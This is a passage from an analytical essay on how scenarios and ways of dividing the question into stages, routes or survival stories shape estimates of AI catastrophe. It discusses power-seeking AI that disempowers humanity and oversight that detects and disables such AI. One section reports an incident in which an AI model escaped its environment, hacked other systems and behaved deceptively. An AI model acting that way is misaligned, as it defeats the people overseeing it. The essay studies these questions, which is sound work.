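| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the topic before. The expert figures come from ten people who called themselves experts, and only two of them changed their answers. Those two could produce the whole four-point fall by each moving down a single range. The pattern in the other rows is firmer, but it fits more than one explanation of what the newcomers were doing.

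There was no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates after an hour-long talk on any alarming subject, or because they felt the speaker expected it, although they answered anonymously. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and its starting average was about three times that of the AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early, the results from the 89 who answered both would overstate the effect.

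The question also differed from the researchers'. People were asked to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes many of the futures in which governments step in. That shrinks the residual considerably before anyone has mentioned danger.

Kestin's counterarguments didn't produce a fall like the one in the earliest AI Impacts poll. Soares could answer each of them, whereas the objections printed under the poll's arguments went unanswered. The two results fit the idea that a reply restores much of an argument's effect, but the evening and the poll also differed in almost every other way. The evening mixed argument with story, and the audience survey can't separate their effects.

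### Stories, headlines and concern

Experiments with randomly assigned texts avoid some of these problems, but most of them measure how worried people are. Tabi Ward led one for an honours thesis, with 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read a short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Half the stories followed a single victim, and half used statistics to describe the scale of the same problem.

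Every kind of story raised concern, and the stories about one victim raised it slightly more than those that gave statistics. Readers also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically accounted for most of the difference in concern. This is the most direct evidence that how a story is told matters when the subject is AI. It doesn't show that vividness raises the judged probability, because someone who reads about one person poisoned by a nerve agent may care more about such attacks while thinking them just as likely as before. The two versions also differed in more than vividness, since the statistics gave readers some information about how common a harm is and the victim's story did not.

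Emotional tone has an effect too. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an Oxford master's project in which 1,200 Americans read about existential risk from AI in different emotional tones. A fearful version raised people's sense of the risk most, while a hopeful one raised their support for regulation more than the fearful one did. Any comparison between a frightening scenario and a dry summary will therefore confound the effect of detail with the effect of fear, unless the study is designed to separate them.

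In the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. Across three experiments, they assigned 10,800 people to read either nothing or five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in the same style.

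The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent drop in concern about immediate harms.

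These ratings can't be turned into probabilities. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and a person can come to think AI is more capable of mass murder without thinking it will commit mass murder. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and separated capability from likelihood in later experiments, but the effect they report for catastrophic risks is on capability. In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, so some of the effect may have come from people taking a more negative view of AI in general. The five headlines also don't amount to a scenario, because none has room to explain how one event leads to the next.

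### Experts

The one experiment that gave experts a vivid AI scenario found no clear effect on their views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning and gave each one of four readings. One was a near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose for its vividness and emotional force. Another, meant as a baseline, was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level machines. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

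Concern rose a little overall, but no reading raised it significantly more than any other. One expert, asked what was wrong with the text, replied that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 people in the experiment got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If their answers varied as much afterwards as before, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for the difference to be statistically significant. None of the headlines in the much larger experiments had an effect half that big. Comparing each expert's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive than that, but it could still easily have missed a modest effect of the scenario.

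Experts still disagreed after much longer exposure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and arguing in the spring of 2023. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' odds rose by about a fifth and the worried group's fell by about a quarter, so the changes were similar in relative terms, although the worried group's was 250 times larger in percentage points. Many participants didn't attribute their own change of mind to the arguments.

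The participants already knew a great deal, and they included people from both sides. But if hearing more about how AI could go wrong raised everyone's estimate, 80 hours of it should have raised the sceptics' estimate by more than 0.02 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the sceptics seldom found theoretical arguments persuasive and said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. It lists the effect of different "stories" on forecasts as a question for later research.

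### A real incident

Members of the public may respond to real events in the same way. In July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recorded focus groups' moment-by-moment reactions to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. These convinced liberals fairly well, but not conservatives. The August script replaced them with a plain account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and catastrophic risks that the July groups had dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible to people.

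Engagious was testing campaign messages. It reports no probabilities, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. Still, the case shows why the effect of adding detail is hard to interpret. The Hugging Face story was more detailed than a list of worried executives, but it was also news. Someone who becomes more worried on learning that something has happened is responding to evidence, which an equally detailed invented story would not provide.

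### The experiment that is missing

The obvious invented story to test is *AI 2027*, a long scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025 about AI improving itself at an accelerating rate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the scenario "feels" unrealistic to the public because people have a poor grasp of exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for getting them to act, but they didn't measure how anyone responded to *AI 2027*. No published study appears to have asked people for the probability of AI catastrophe before and after they read *AI 2027*, or to have varied only the amount of detail in any scenario of AI catastrophe.

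Clearer Thinking, which studies how people reason, made nearly the right comparison. It showed 200 people a one-sentence definition of each of 16 concerns about AI, and showed 203 others the same definitions followed by longer descriptions with examples. But it asked people to rate how concerned they were about each one on a five-point scale, rather than how likely it was, and the longer descriptions explained each concern as well as giving examples.

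Among the studies that did ask the public for a probability, a few abstract sentences raised the average by about one percentage point, while a news item or an evening's discussion raised it by six or seven. Richer detail may explain the difference of about five points, but any of several other factors could also account for it. The richer material took longer, came from well-known people or trusted outlets, and in the Harvard case reached an audience that had come to hear it. The studies also asked different questions in different years.

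A proper test would randomly assign what people read first, then ask everyone the same question, such as "How likely is it that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" Everyone would answer by typing a percentage.

| Condition | What people read | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | The question alone | The starting level |
| Unpacked | A list of routes to extinction, ending "or in any other way" | Whether naming routes changes the estimate |
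| Single story | One route, told as a chain of events with people, places and dates | Whether a story raises the estimate for its ending |
| Safe outcome | An equally long and detailed story in which people keep control of AI | Whether detail on the other side lowers it |

Even these four groups would not quite isolate the effect of detail, because the story gives readers a cause as well as particulars. A fifth group should read an outline with the same causes in the same order, but without the names, dates and dialogue. If the outline raised estimates as much as the full story, the causes would explain the increase. If only the full story raised them, readers would be giving weight to invented particulars, which are no evidence for the ending. A simpler possibility is that reading at length about powerful AI makes people worry, however the story ends. In that case, the safe story would raise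 estimates too.

Such an experiment would need about 5,500 people. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two conditions requires about 1,100 people in each of the five. Asking everyone for an estimate beforehand would reduce that number, but people might then stick to their first answer, as 65% of those in the AI Impacts poll did. It would be safer to ask only once and pay for the extra readers.

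## Dividing AI catastrophe into stages, routes and ways of surviving

Some people estimate the risk from AI by dividing the question into parts, giving each part a probability and calculating the overall probability from these. The parts may be stages that must all occur before there is a catastrophe, routes that would each be enough to cause one, or ways humanity could survive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model made of stages conjunctive and a model made of routes disjunctive.

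### Carlsmith's six stages

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on the risk that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided this outcome into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had occurred. The forecasting firm Good Judgment later had superforecasters estimate the same probabilities. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares their answers with his.

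| Stage, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, advanced AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
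| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a stage, such as one that begins when somebody accidentally releases a dangerous system. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the parts are enough to double the original figure. The overall estimate reaches 10% if each of the first five estimates rises by about a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%.

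He also tried using only three stages: advanced AI becomes possible, safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. His estimates of 65%, 35% and 20% again gave about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave the same stages 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought this was still a bit too low.

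### Soares's many ways to fail

Soares set out his own view a year after Carlsmith's report. Posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he wrote that people kept taking him to believe that catastrophe was a small target which humanity would somehow manage to hit. He believes the opposite, that survival is the small target, and he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.)

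He lists more than a dozen things that have to go right, in three groups, and failure at almost any of them is a route to ruin. The state of the world must allow a leading developer enough time to build a safe system and use it well, without governments getting in the way. Researchers must solve the technical problem, which includes spotting every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation that gets there first must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must not leak its technology to less careful rivals.

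Soares gives no probability for any single requirement. If there were twelve, and each had a 90% chance of being met independently of the others, humanity would have a 28% chance of meeting them all, so the risk of ruin would be 72%. A reader who thought each requirement this likely to be met would still have to conclude that ruin was more likely than not.

Soares acknowledges that the requirements aren't independent. A civilisation that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the next, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the requirements' separate probabilities. He also says that lengthening the list can't lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. For example, if there is a 10% chance that people are capable of meeting every requirement, the probability of survival is at least 10%. His pessimism therefore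 depends much less on the length of his list than on his low opinion of how governments and companies behave, for which he cites the American response to COVID.

A reader called titotal objected that Soares had left out the premise that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity if it tried. Lists of routes generally have this weakness. Each failure on the list leads to ruin only if several other things happen afterwards, and anyone who counts it as a complete route has assumed that they will.

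### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other outcome. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- AI never becomes extremely powerful, because the science is too hard.
- AI never becomes extremely powerful, because humanity bans the research.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
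- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these to layers of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every layer line up. They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the previous ones have failed. Someone who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of working gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

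| Imagined reader | Science too hard | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These totals aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith considers only the period up to 2070. Their definition of destruction also includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

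They conclude that it is hard to keep the total probability of destruction below 5% without being very confident in particular stories. Even someone who gives the first two stories a combined 80% chance needs at least a 75% chance that one of the other two works. They also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of their probabilities of destruction. The optimist puts survival at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34%, a ratio of about three, so the disagreement looks much smaller when the question is about survival.

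If any one of four things would save humanity, humanity is lost only when all four fail, and those failures are stages in Carlsmith's sense. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the same structure in a review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book. He considered five ways to avoid extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI and, according to Harms, an alignment researcher at Soares's institute, gave them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The blogger called himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, though he also thought a risk of that size was insane. Cappelen and colleagues use the same kind of multiplication to argue that the danger is hard to dismiss, so which side the structure supports depends on the probabilities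 used.

### How small errors add up

If a catastrophe requires six stages, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If any one of five independent routes is enough to cause it, and each is 5% likely, its probability is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. So a list of likely stages and a list of unlikely routes can lead to nearly the same risk. Small errors in the individual estimates can change either result a lot if they all go in the same direction.

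| Division | Total risk | Every part 2 points lower | Every part 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six stages at 80% | 26% | 23% | 30% |
| Five independent routes at 5% | 23% | 14% | 30% |
| Four ways of surviving at 50% | 6.3% | 7.3% | 5.3% |

One person makes all the estimates, so that person's habits affect every one of them, and the resulting errors don't partly cancel out as random ones would. A common habit is to avoid extreme numbers. In the noise model, where people sometimes misread their own memories, answers move towards 50%. With a misreading rate of 5%, someone who believes that each stage has an 80% chance will say 77%, and six such stages multiply to 21% instead of 26%. Someone who believes that each route has a 5% chance will say 9.5%, and five such routes combine to 39% instead of 23%. The same habit therefore makes the person who thinks in stages underestimate the risk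 and the person who thinks in routes overestimate it. It doesn't affect the moderate optimist's four survival stories, because they are already at 50%.

The total also depends on how the routes are related. Five routes at 5% each give 23% only if they are independent. The total is 25% if no two can happen together, and 5% if they all depend on the same event, so that either all five happen or none does. Someone who lists a hacked power grid, hacked banks and hacked hospitals as separate routes may have described a single danger three times.

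### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He had listed six stages Trump had to pass and given each a 50% chance. The following spring, when Trump had passed four of them, Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

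Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply stages usually go wrong in three ways. First, they don't make each estimate conditional on the earlier stages. Even people who know the rule find it hard to apply, because imagining that Trump has got through four stages changes their minds less than watching him do it. Second, they overlook other paths to the outcome, so some of the stages they list aren't necessary. Third, they give middling probabilities to everything. This lets anyone bring the total close to zero by adding stages, which will tempt a motivated sceptic.

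The example is weaker than the argument. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy. By spring, traders in the markets also knew much more than the fact that Trump had passed four stages. And Yudkowsky picked this forecast after seeing it fail, so we can't learn from it how often such forecasts fail.

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier ones, as a footnote in his post said, and that he knew of no alternative path likely enough to matter. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and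 had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. But he agreed that it is hard to fully imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened, and that such predictions deserve less trust as a result.

Kaufman also admitted that his first version had too many categories of "other" problems, which together had a 75% chance of preventing his revival. Support theory would predict such a high total when someone unpacks failure. According to Kaufman, Yudkowsky still regarded the corrected model as an "unpacking" trick.

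Kaufman points out that businesses routinely multiply estimates for each step to predict how many people will complete a whole series, and that this works better than guessing the final figure. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that identified many superforecasters, recalled that the top forecasters used the method constantly. These are good reasons not to treat every such multiplication as a fallacy. But a business can correct its estimates by observing thousands of customers at each step, which nobody can do for the disempowerment of humanity.

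Carlsmith had anticipated most of these criticisms. He warned that he might not be updating enough on earlier stages and that the total might depend on how many stages he used. He also treated his 5% as a lower bound because some catastrophes would skip a stage. He meant the shorter version as a check, but it isn't a strong one, because by then he was used to thinking in six stages and had tried to keep the versions consistent.

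### The same error in reverse

A list of routes can mislead in the opposite direction. Anyone who finds it hard to say "one in a thousand" will give each route a few per cent, and can then reach a high total by adding more routes. Soares raises this objection to his own argument, calling it the "dual fallacy". His answer about competence addresses the part about correlation, but not people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. He assigns no numbers to his requirements, so readers can't check whether he has made that mistake. They also can't check when someone says only that the case for doom is disjunctive and so suggests a large total.

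To criticize the use of stages, Harms divides the next hundred years into single years and asks how likely humanity is to survive superintelligent AI in each one. For a year like 2093, about which nobody knows anything, 99% may feel like a modest answer. But giving that answer for every year implies a survival chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Dividing survival into many stages is the same as dividing doom into many routes, and the calculated risk is high only because 99% felt high enough for each year.

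Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three of Yudkowsky's errors. Bentham's Bulldog had already said that his estimates were conditional, and that people make the opposite error when they forget to multiply the probabilities an argument needs. Harms thinks that calling an estimate conditional doesn't make it conditional, and he lists routes that the five steps leave out, including gradual disempowerment by AI that no one meant to be harmful and a single rogue system among many safe ones. He also mentions misuse by people, though Bentham's Bulldog had given that a separate probability of 8%. The omitted routes are a fair objection to using 2.6% as the total risk from AI, but they don't show that it is wrong for the outcome Bentham's Bulldog was estimating.

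### Are the stage estimates too low or too high?

Support theory describes how people judge a probability directly, so it applies to Carlsmith's judgments of the six stages but not to the multiplication that produced his 5%. The alternative to each stage is a residual. If that residual loses support, as residuals did when people judged suspects and college majors, the stage's probability will be too high, and so will the product.

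This is the opposite of what Yudkowsky expects. If six stages each deserve 80% and the residual keeps only 80% of its support, a person will give each stage 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 83%, and the total rises from 26% to 33%. The pull towards the middle lowered the same total to 21%. A person who made both errors would move each stage from 80% to 83% and then back to exactly 80%, and would get the right total by luck. With other values the total would be too high or too low, and no one has measured the size of either error for questions about AI.

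Both predictions may not hold in Carlsmith's case. Before giving the fourth stage 65%, he described several ways it might not happen, such as smaller accidents that prompt people to act in time, which should have restored some of the residual's support. Contrary to Yudkowsky's first point, updating fully on earlier stages needn't raise the probability of later ones. Trump's early wins made further wins more likely, but a trillion-dollar disaster caused by AI might frighten governments into stopping the next stage.

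The superforecasters' answers come closest to a test. Their median estimates for the six stages multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole was 1%, five times as high. Rating the stages too low would produce such a gap, but so can multiplying medians, even when every forecaster's answers are consistent. For example, if three forecasters give two stages 10% and 90%, 20% and 20%, and 90% and 10%, their totals are 9%, 4% and 9%, and the median total is 9%. But the median for each stage is 20%, and those medians multiply to 4%.

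Even if individual superforecasters did give a higher figure for the whole than their stages implied, the higher figure could be the wrong one. In the noise model, a misreading rate of less than 1% would turn a credence of 0.2% into an answer of 1%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report in the same format as the other early reviewers, gave stage estimates that multiply to about 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. This gap can't come from taking medians across forecasters, since all the estimates are his, but his overall figure may include catastrophes that skip a stage.

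Good Judgment asked each superforecaster whether, and in which direction, their multiplied estimate differed from the one they would have given directly. The answers would reveal inconsistency within one person, but not which estimate was closer to the truth. To find that out, researchers would need chains of events that have already finished, such as elections, product launches and knockout tournaments. They could take the stages that forecasters had given an 80% chance and, where the earlier stages had occurred, count how many of these did too. A result of 90% would mean Yudkowsky is right about the direction of the error, while 70% would make the discounted residual the better explanation.

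Two further comparisons would help to identify the cause. Before a tournament, fans could estimate their team's chance of winning the final if it gets there. Those whose team did get there could estimate it again on the eve of the match. If the second estimate were usually higher, and closer to how often such teams win, people would be failing to update on imagined victories. Researchers could also ask one group about a stage in the usual way and another group about the same stage with the alternatives spelled out. A lower estimate in the second group would point to residual discounting. Results from football might not carry over to AI, where the stages are vaguer and people know less, but the second comparison would work just as well with Carlsmith's own stages.

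The definitions of the stages matter too. The same superforecasters gave an 80% chance that advanced AI, as Carlsmith defines it, would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to justify the gap. Replacing 80% with 40% at the first stage would halve the final estimate of catastrophe if the estimates for the later stages stayed the same.

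### What a list does to someone who never multiplies

Most readers of these arguments don't do the calculation. They read the list and then judge the risk directly. Support theory predicts that, as with the play that might close early, unpacking catastrophe will raise their estimate and unpacking survival will lower it, even if the list contains no new evidence. There is therefore no neutral way to divide the question. Dividing only one side favors that side, and dividing both doesn't guarantee balance, because a longer or more persuasive list on one side would still move the estimate.

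The prediction assumes that listing items increases their support. The experiments with atypical examples showed that listing weak items can have the opposite effect. This could happen with the survival stories, because Cappelen and colleagues follow each one with reasons to expect it to fail. They say they want to shift the burden of proof, so that sceptics have to explain how humanity will survive and can't just call the stories of destruction speculative. A reader who had vaguely assumed that things would work out may become less confident after reading four specific survival stories, each with a serious problem. For that reader, unpacking survival would raise the judged probability of catastrophe.

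Lists of stages are just as hard to classify. A reader could see Carlsmith's six stages as obstacles to disaster and feel reassured, or could read them as one connected story and find it more believable because of its detail, as people do when they commit the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith also rewrote his argument in positive terms, as a series of ways humanity could turn out to be fine, to reduce the effect of the framing. He already knew his numbers by then, and the positive version gave the 95% chance of safety that they implied. Testing whether the framing matters would require giving each version to a different group of people who had seen neither, and asking both groups how likely the catastrophe is.

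## Whether a scenario creates the judged probability or brings out an earlier belief

Suppose someone says there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, reads a detailed scenario in which it does, and then says 12%. How much weight the 12% deserves depends on why the estimate rose.

A person might give a different probability of extinction after reading a scenario for three reasons. The first is reporting, where they already had a credence and the scenario changed only the number they gave for it. They may have believed something like 12% for years but felt foolish saying so. The second is construction, where they had no number until someone asked, and then put one together from whatever support came to mind, including support from the scenario. The third is learning, where they found out about a route to extinction they hadn't considered and were right to revise.

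Bayes' theorem revises the probabilities of possibilities a person already has in mind, but it doesn't cover adding a new one. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, in which the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratios between them stay the same. Our reader might at first consider only survival, at 95%, and extinction through a war fought with AI weapons, at 5%. They then read about an engineered pandemic and give it 7%. Under the rule, survival falls to 88.35% and war to 4.65%, and the total for extinction rises to 11.65%. The rule doesn't specify where the 7% comes from, so the person may still construct that number on the spot.

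### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Reporting | Construction | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again weeks later | Back to 5%, unless the scenario removed a lasting reluctance to say 12% | Falls towards 5% | Stays near 12% while the person remembers the reason |
| Show a packed and an unpacked question side by side | The same answer to both | Closer answers than when people see only one | The same answer to both, near 12% |
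| Add an equally detailed story of survival | Little change | Falls towards 5% | Falls only if the story contains something new |
| Ask people who know the subject well | Little change | A small rise, because they already have most of the material in mind | Little change |

Familiarity is the least useful of these tests, since every explanation predicts that experts will change their estimates less than newcomers. The delay test is better, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. A researcher could reduce this problem by changing the answer format at the second interview, but the new format could also affect the answers. Comparing the delayed answers with those of a group first asked after the delay would avoid both problems.

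Seeing both questions helps only if the person notices that they describe the same event. Most of the students who judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller saw both statements. If a person agrees that the event is the same and still gives two different answers, the difference would be much harder to explain by reporting or learning.

### How far the AI evidence gets

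Nobody seems to have run the delay test on estimates of AI catastrophe. AI Impacts asked for both of its estimates in one sitting, and Kestin and Soares stopped collecting estimates at the end of the evening. The test is practical, though. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI chatbot. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was no higher two months later, as we would expect if people had learned something from the conversation. But the chatbot was rebutting specific claims with facts, and a scenario about the future contains fewer facts.

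The nearest evidence on side-by-side questions is the gap in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9%, while the 1,321 who saw the basic question about extinction or disempowerment gave a mean of 16.2%. A respondent who already had a single probability in mind for the end of human control should have given closer answers within one sitting. But the questions differ enough in meaning that some respondents may have had good reasons for the gap, and respondents didn't see the two questions together or have a chance to reconcile their answers.

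No one has tested how reading a scenario in which AI turns out safe changes people's estimates. The counterarguments in AI Impacts' earliest poll come closest, and most people who changed their estimates after reading them gave lower ones. But an objection to an argument gives readers a reason to revise their estimates that a pleasant story doesn't.

At the Harvard evening, newcomers' estimates rose by 12 points, while those of people who already knew the arguments well barely moved. Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between familiarity and the estimates people gave beforehand, but afterwards less familiar people tended to give higher estimates. The newcomers' rise looks like learning that the others had done earlier, but if so, the others should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers.

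So the newcomers' rise may not last, as we would expect if the scenario created the probability they gave. Or people who read more about the subject may learn the arguments on both sides, which roughly cancel out. Selection is another possibility, because a newcomer who spends an evening at a talk on extinction is probably more worried than most newcomers. A survey of the same audience six months later would help, particularly if it included a question about what they had read since.

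Kestin and Soares also found that confidence rose most among people with little prior familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and that people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident in them (a correlation of 0.29). They interpret this as a sign of real belief updating. But it is weak evidence that people learned something rather than constructed an answer, because after hearing an hour of reasons, people will probably find an answer easier to give, and may feel surer of it, whether or not the reasons are new.

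### Putting money on it

If a scenario changed only the probabilities people report, it shouldn't change their bets or purchases. Choices are therefore a useful check on whether the scenario changed more than the reported numbers, though a price isn't a probability. *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method* (Wakker, 2002) describes a person who would accept $300,000 for certain in place of a ticket that pays $1 million if an event happens. They may consider the event 50% likely and dislike risk, in which case they would also accept $300,000 for a ticket on the event *not* happening. Dividing the price by the prize would wrongly give a probability of 30% for each outcome, a total of 60%, even though the person's beliefs are coherent.

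Tversky and Craig Fox dealt with this by splitting a choice into two stages. A person first judges the probability of the event, then gives that probability a weight in the decision:

value of the ticket = v(x) × w(P(A))

Here x is the prize, v(x) is how much the person values it, P(A) is the judged probability and w is a function that turns probabilities into decision weights. Researchers can estimate w from lotteries with known odds, where nobody has to judge a probability, and then use it to infer judged probabilities from prices on uncertain events. If those probabilities were additive, the departure from the standard theory would come from people's attitude to risk. Wakker concludes from the experiments that much, and even most, of the departure comes from how people judge unknown probabilities.

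Options traders are useful to study because they price risk for a living. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professionals to price tickets that offered a chance of a prize. When the odds were known, the traders' prices matched the expected value, so they valued a 30% chance of $100 at $30. When the prize depended on the future price of a stock, their answers violated the standard theory. Fox and colleagues attribute this to subadditive judgments of probability. Because the traders priced known odds accurately, an unusual attitude to risk is unlikely to explain the result.

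Someone who bets on such judgments could lose money. Suppose a trader divides the possible closing prices of a stock into four ranges and judges each one 35% likely. At expected value, the trader would pay $35 for a ticket that pays $100 if the price ends in a given range. All four tickets would cost $140, and exactly one would pay out, so the trader would lose $40 whatever the stock does.

In *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, Fox and Tversky (1998) asked basketball fans to price tickets that would pay if a particular team, division or conference won the 1995 professional playoffs. The fans also judged the probability of each result and priced draws of a poker chip from an urn, where they knew the odds. Under Fox and Tversky's model, a fan who gave a team a 20% chance of winning should value a ticket on that team as much as a 20% chance of the same prize from the urn.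 The fans' prices fitted the model.

Under the standard theory, anyone who dislikes risk should pay at least as much for one ticket on a whole event as for separate tickets on all its parts. The fans broke this rule too. In a second study, Fox and Tversky gave everyone the same information about a simulated economy. When they divided the outcomes in two, the prices were consistent with the rule and the judged probabilities added up to nearly 100%. With finer divisions, the parts together cost more than the whole, and their judged probabilities also added up to more than the whole's. In 1999, Fox had basketball fans rate the strength of the teams as well. He could link the ratings to the judged probabilities, and those to the fans' choices.

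Studies of insurance provide the most direct evidence about the effect of descriptions. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight to London. People offered an average of $12.03 for cover against death for any reason, while other people offered $14.12 for terrorism alone and $10.31 for mechanical failure alone. The last two offers add up to $24.43, about twice the offer for the policy that includes both risks. In another question, people offered more for hospital insurance that covered "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered "any reason".

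These purchases were hypothetical, and a higher price for terrorism cover may reflect dread more than a higher judged probability. Heath and Tversky (1991) also found, in *Preference and Belief*, that people who feel knowledgeable about a subject will pay a significant premium to bet on their own judgment rather than on an equally likely chance event. Basketball fans presumably feel this way about basketball, but if the premium raised all of a fan's prices by the same proportion, it wouldn't explain why the parts cost more than the whole.

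Splitting a range of outcomes into more contracts raised its implied probability in the markets that Sonnemann and colleagues studied, even though anyone who spots such errors can profit from them. *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) also reports persistent misalignment between the prices of logically related contracts.

So a description changes more than what people say. This counts against the narrowest form of reporting, in which people know what they believe and only have trouble expressing it as a percentage. It doesn't decide between construction and learning, because people act on new beliefs as well as old ones. The experiments also don't show how scenarios affect choices about AI. The nearest equivalent would be to ask readers, before and after a scenario, how much they would give up to reduce the risk, and whether they would actually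 give it up.

### A theory of choice that depends on the description

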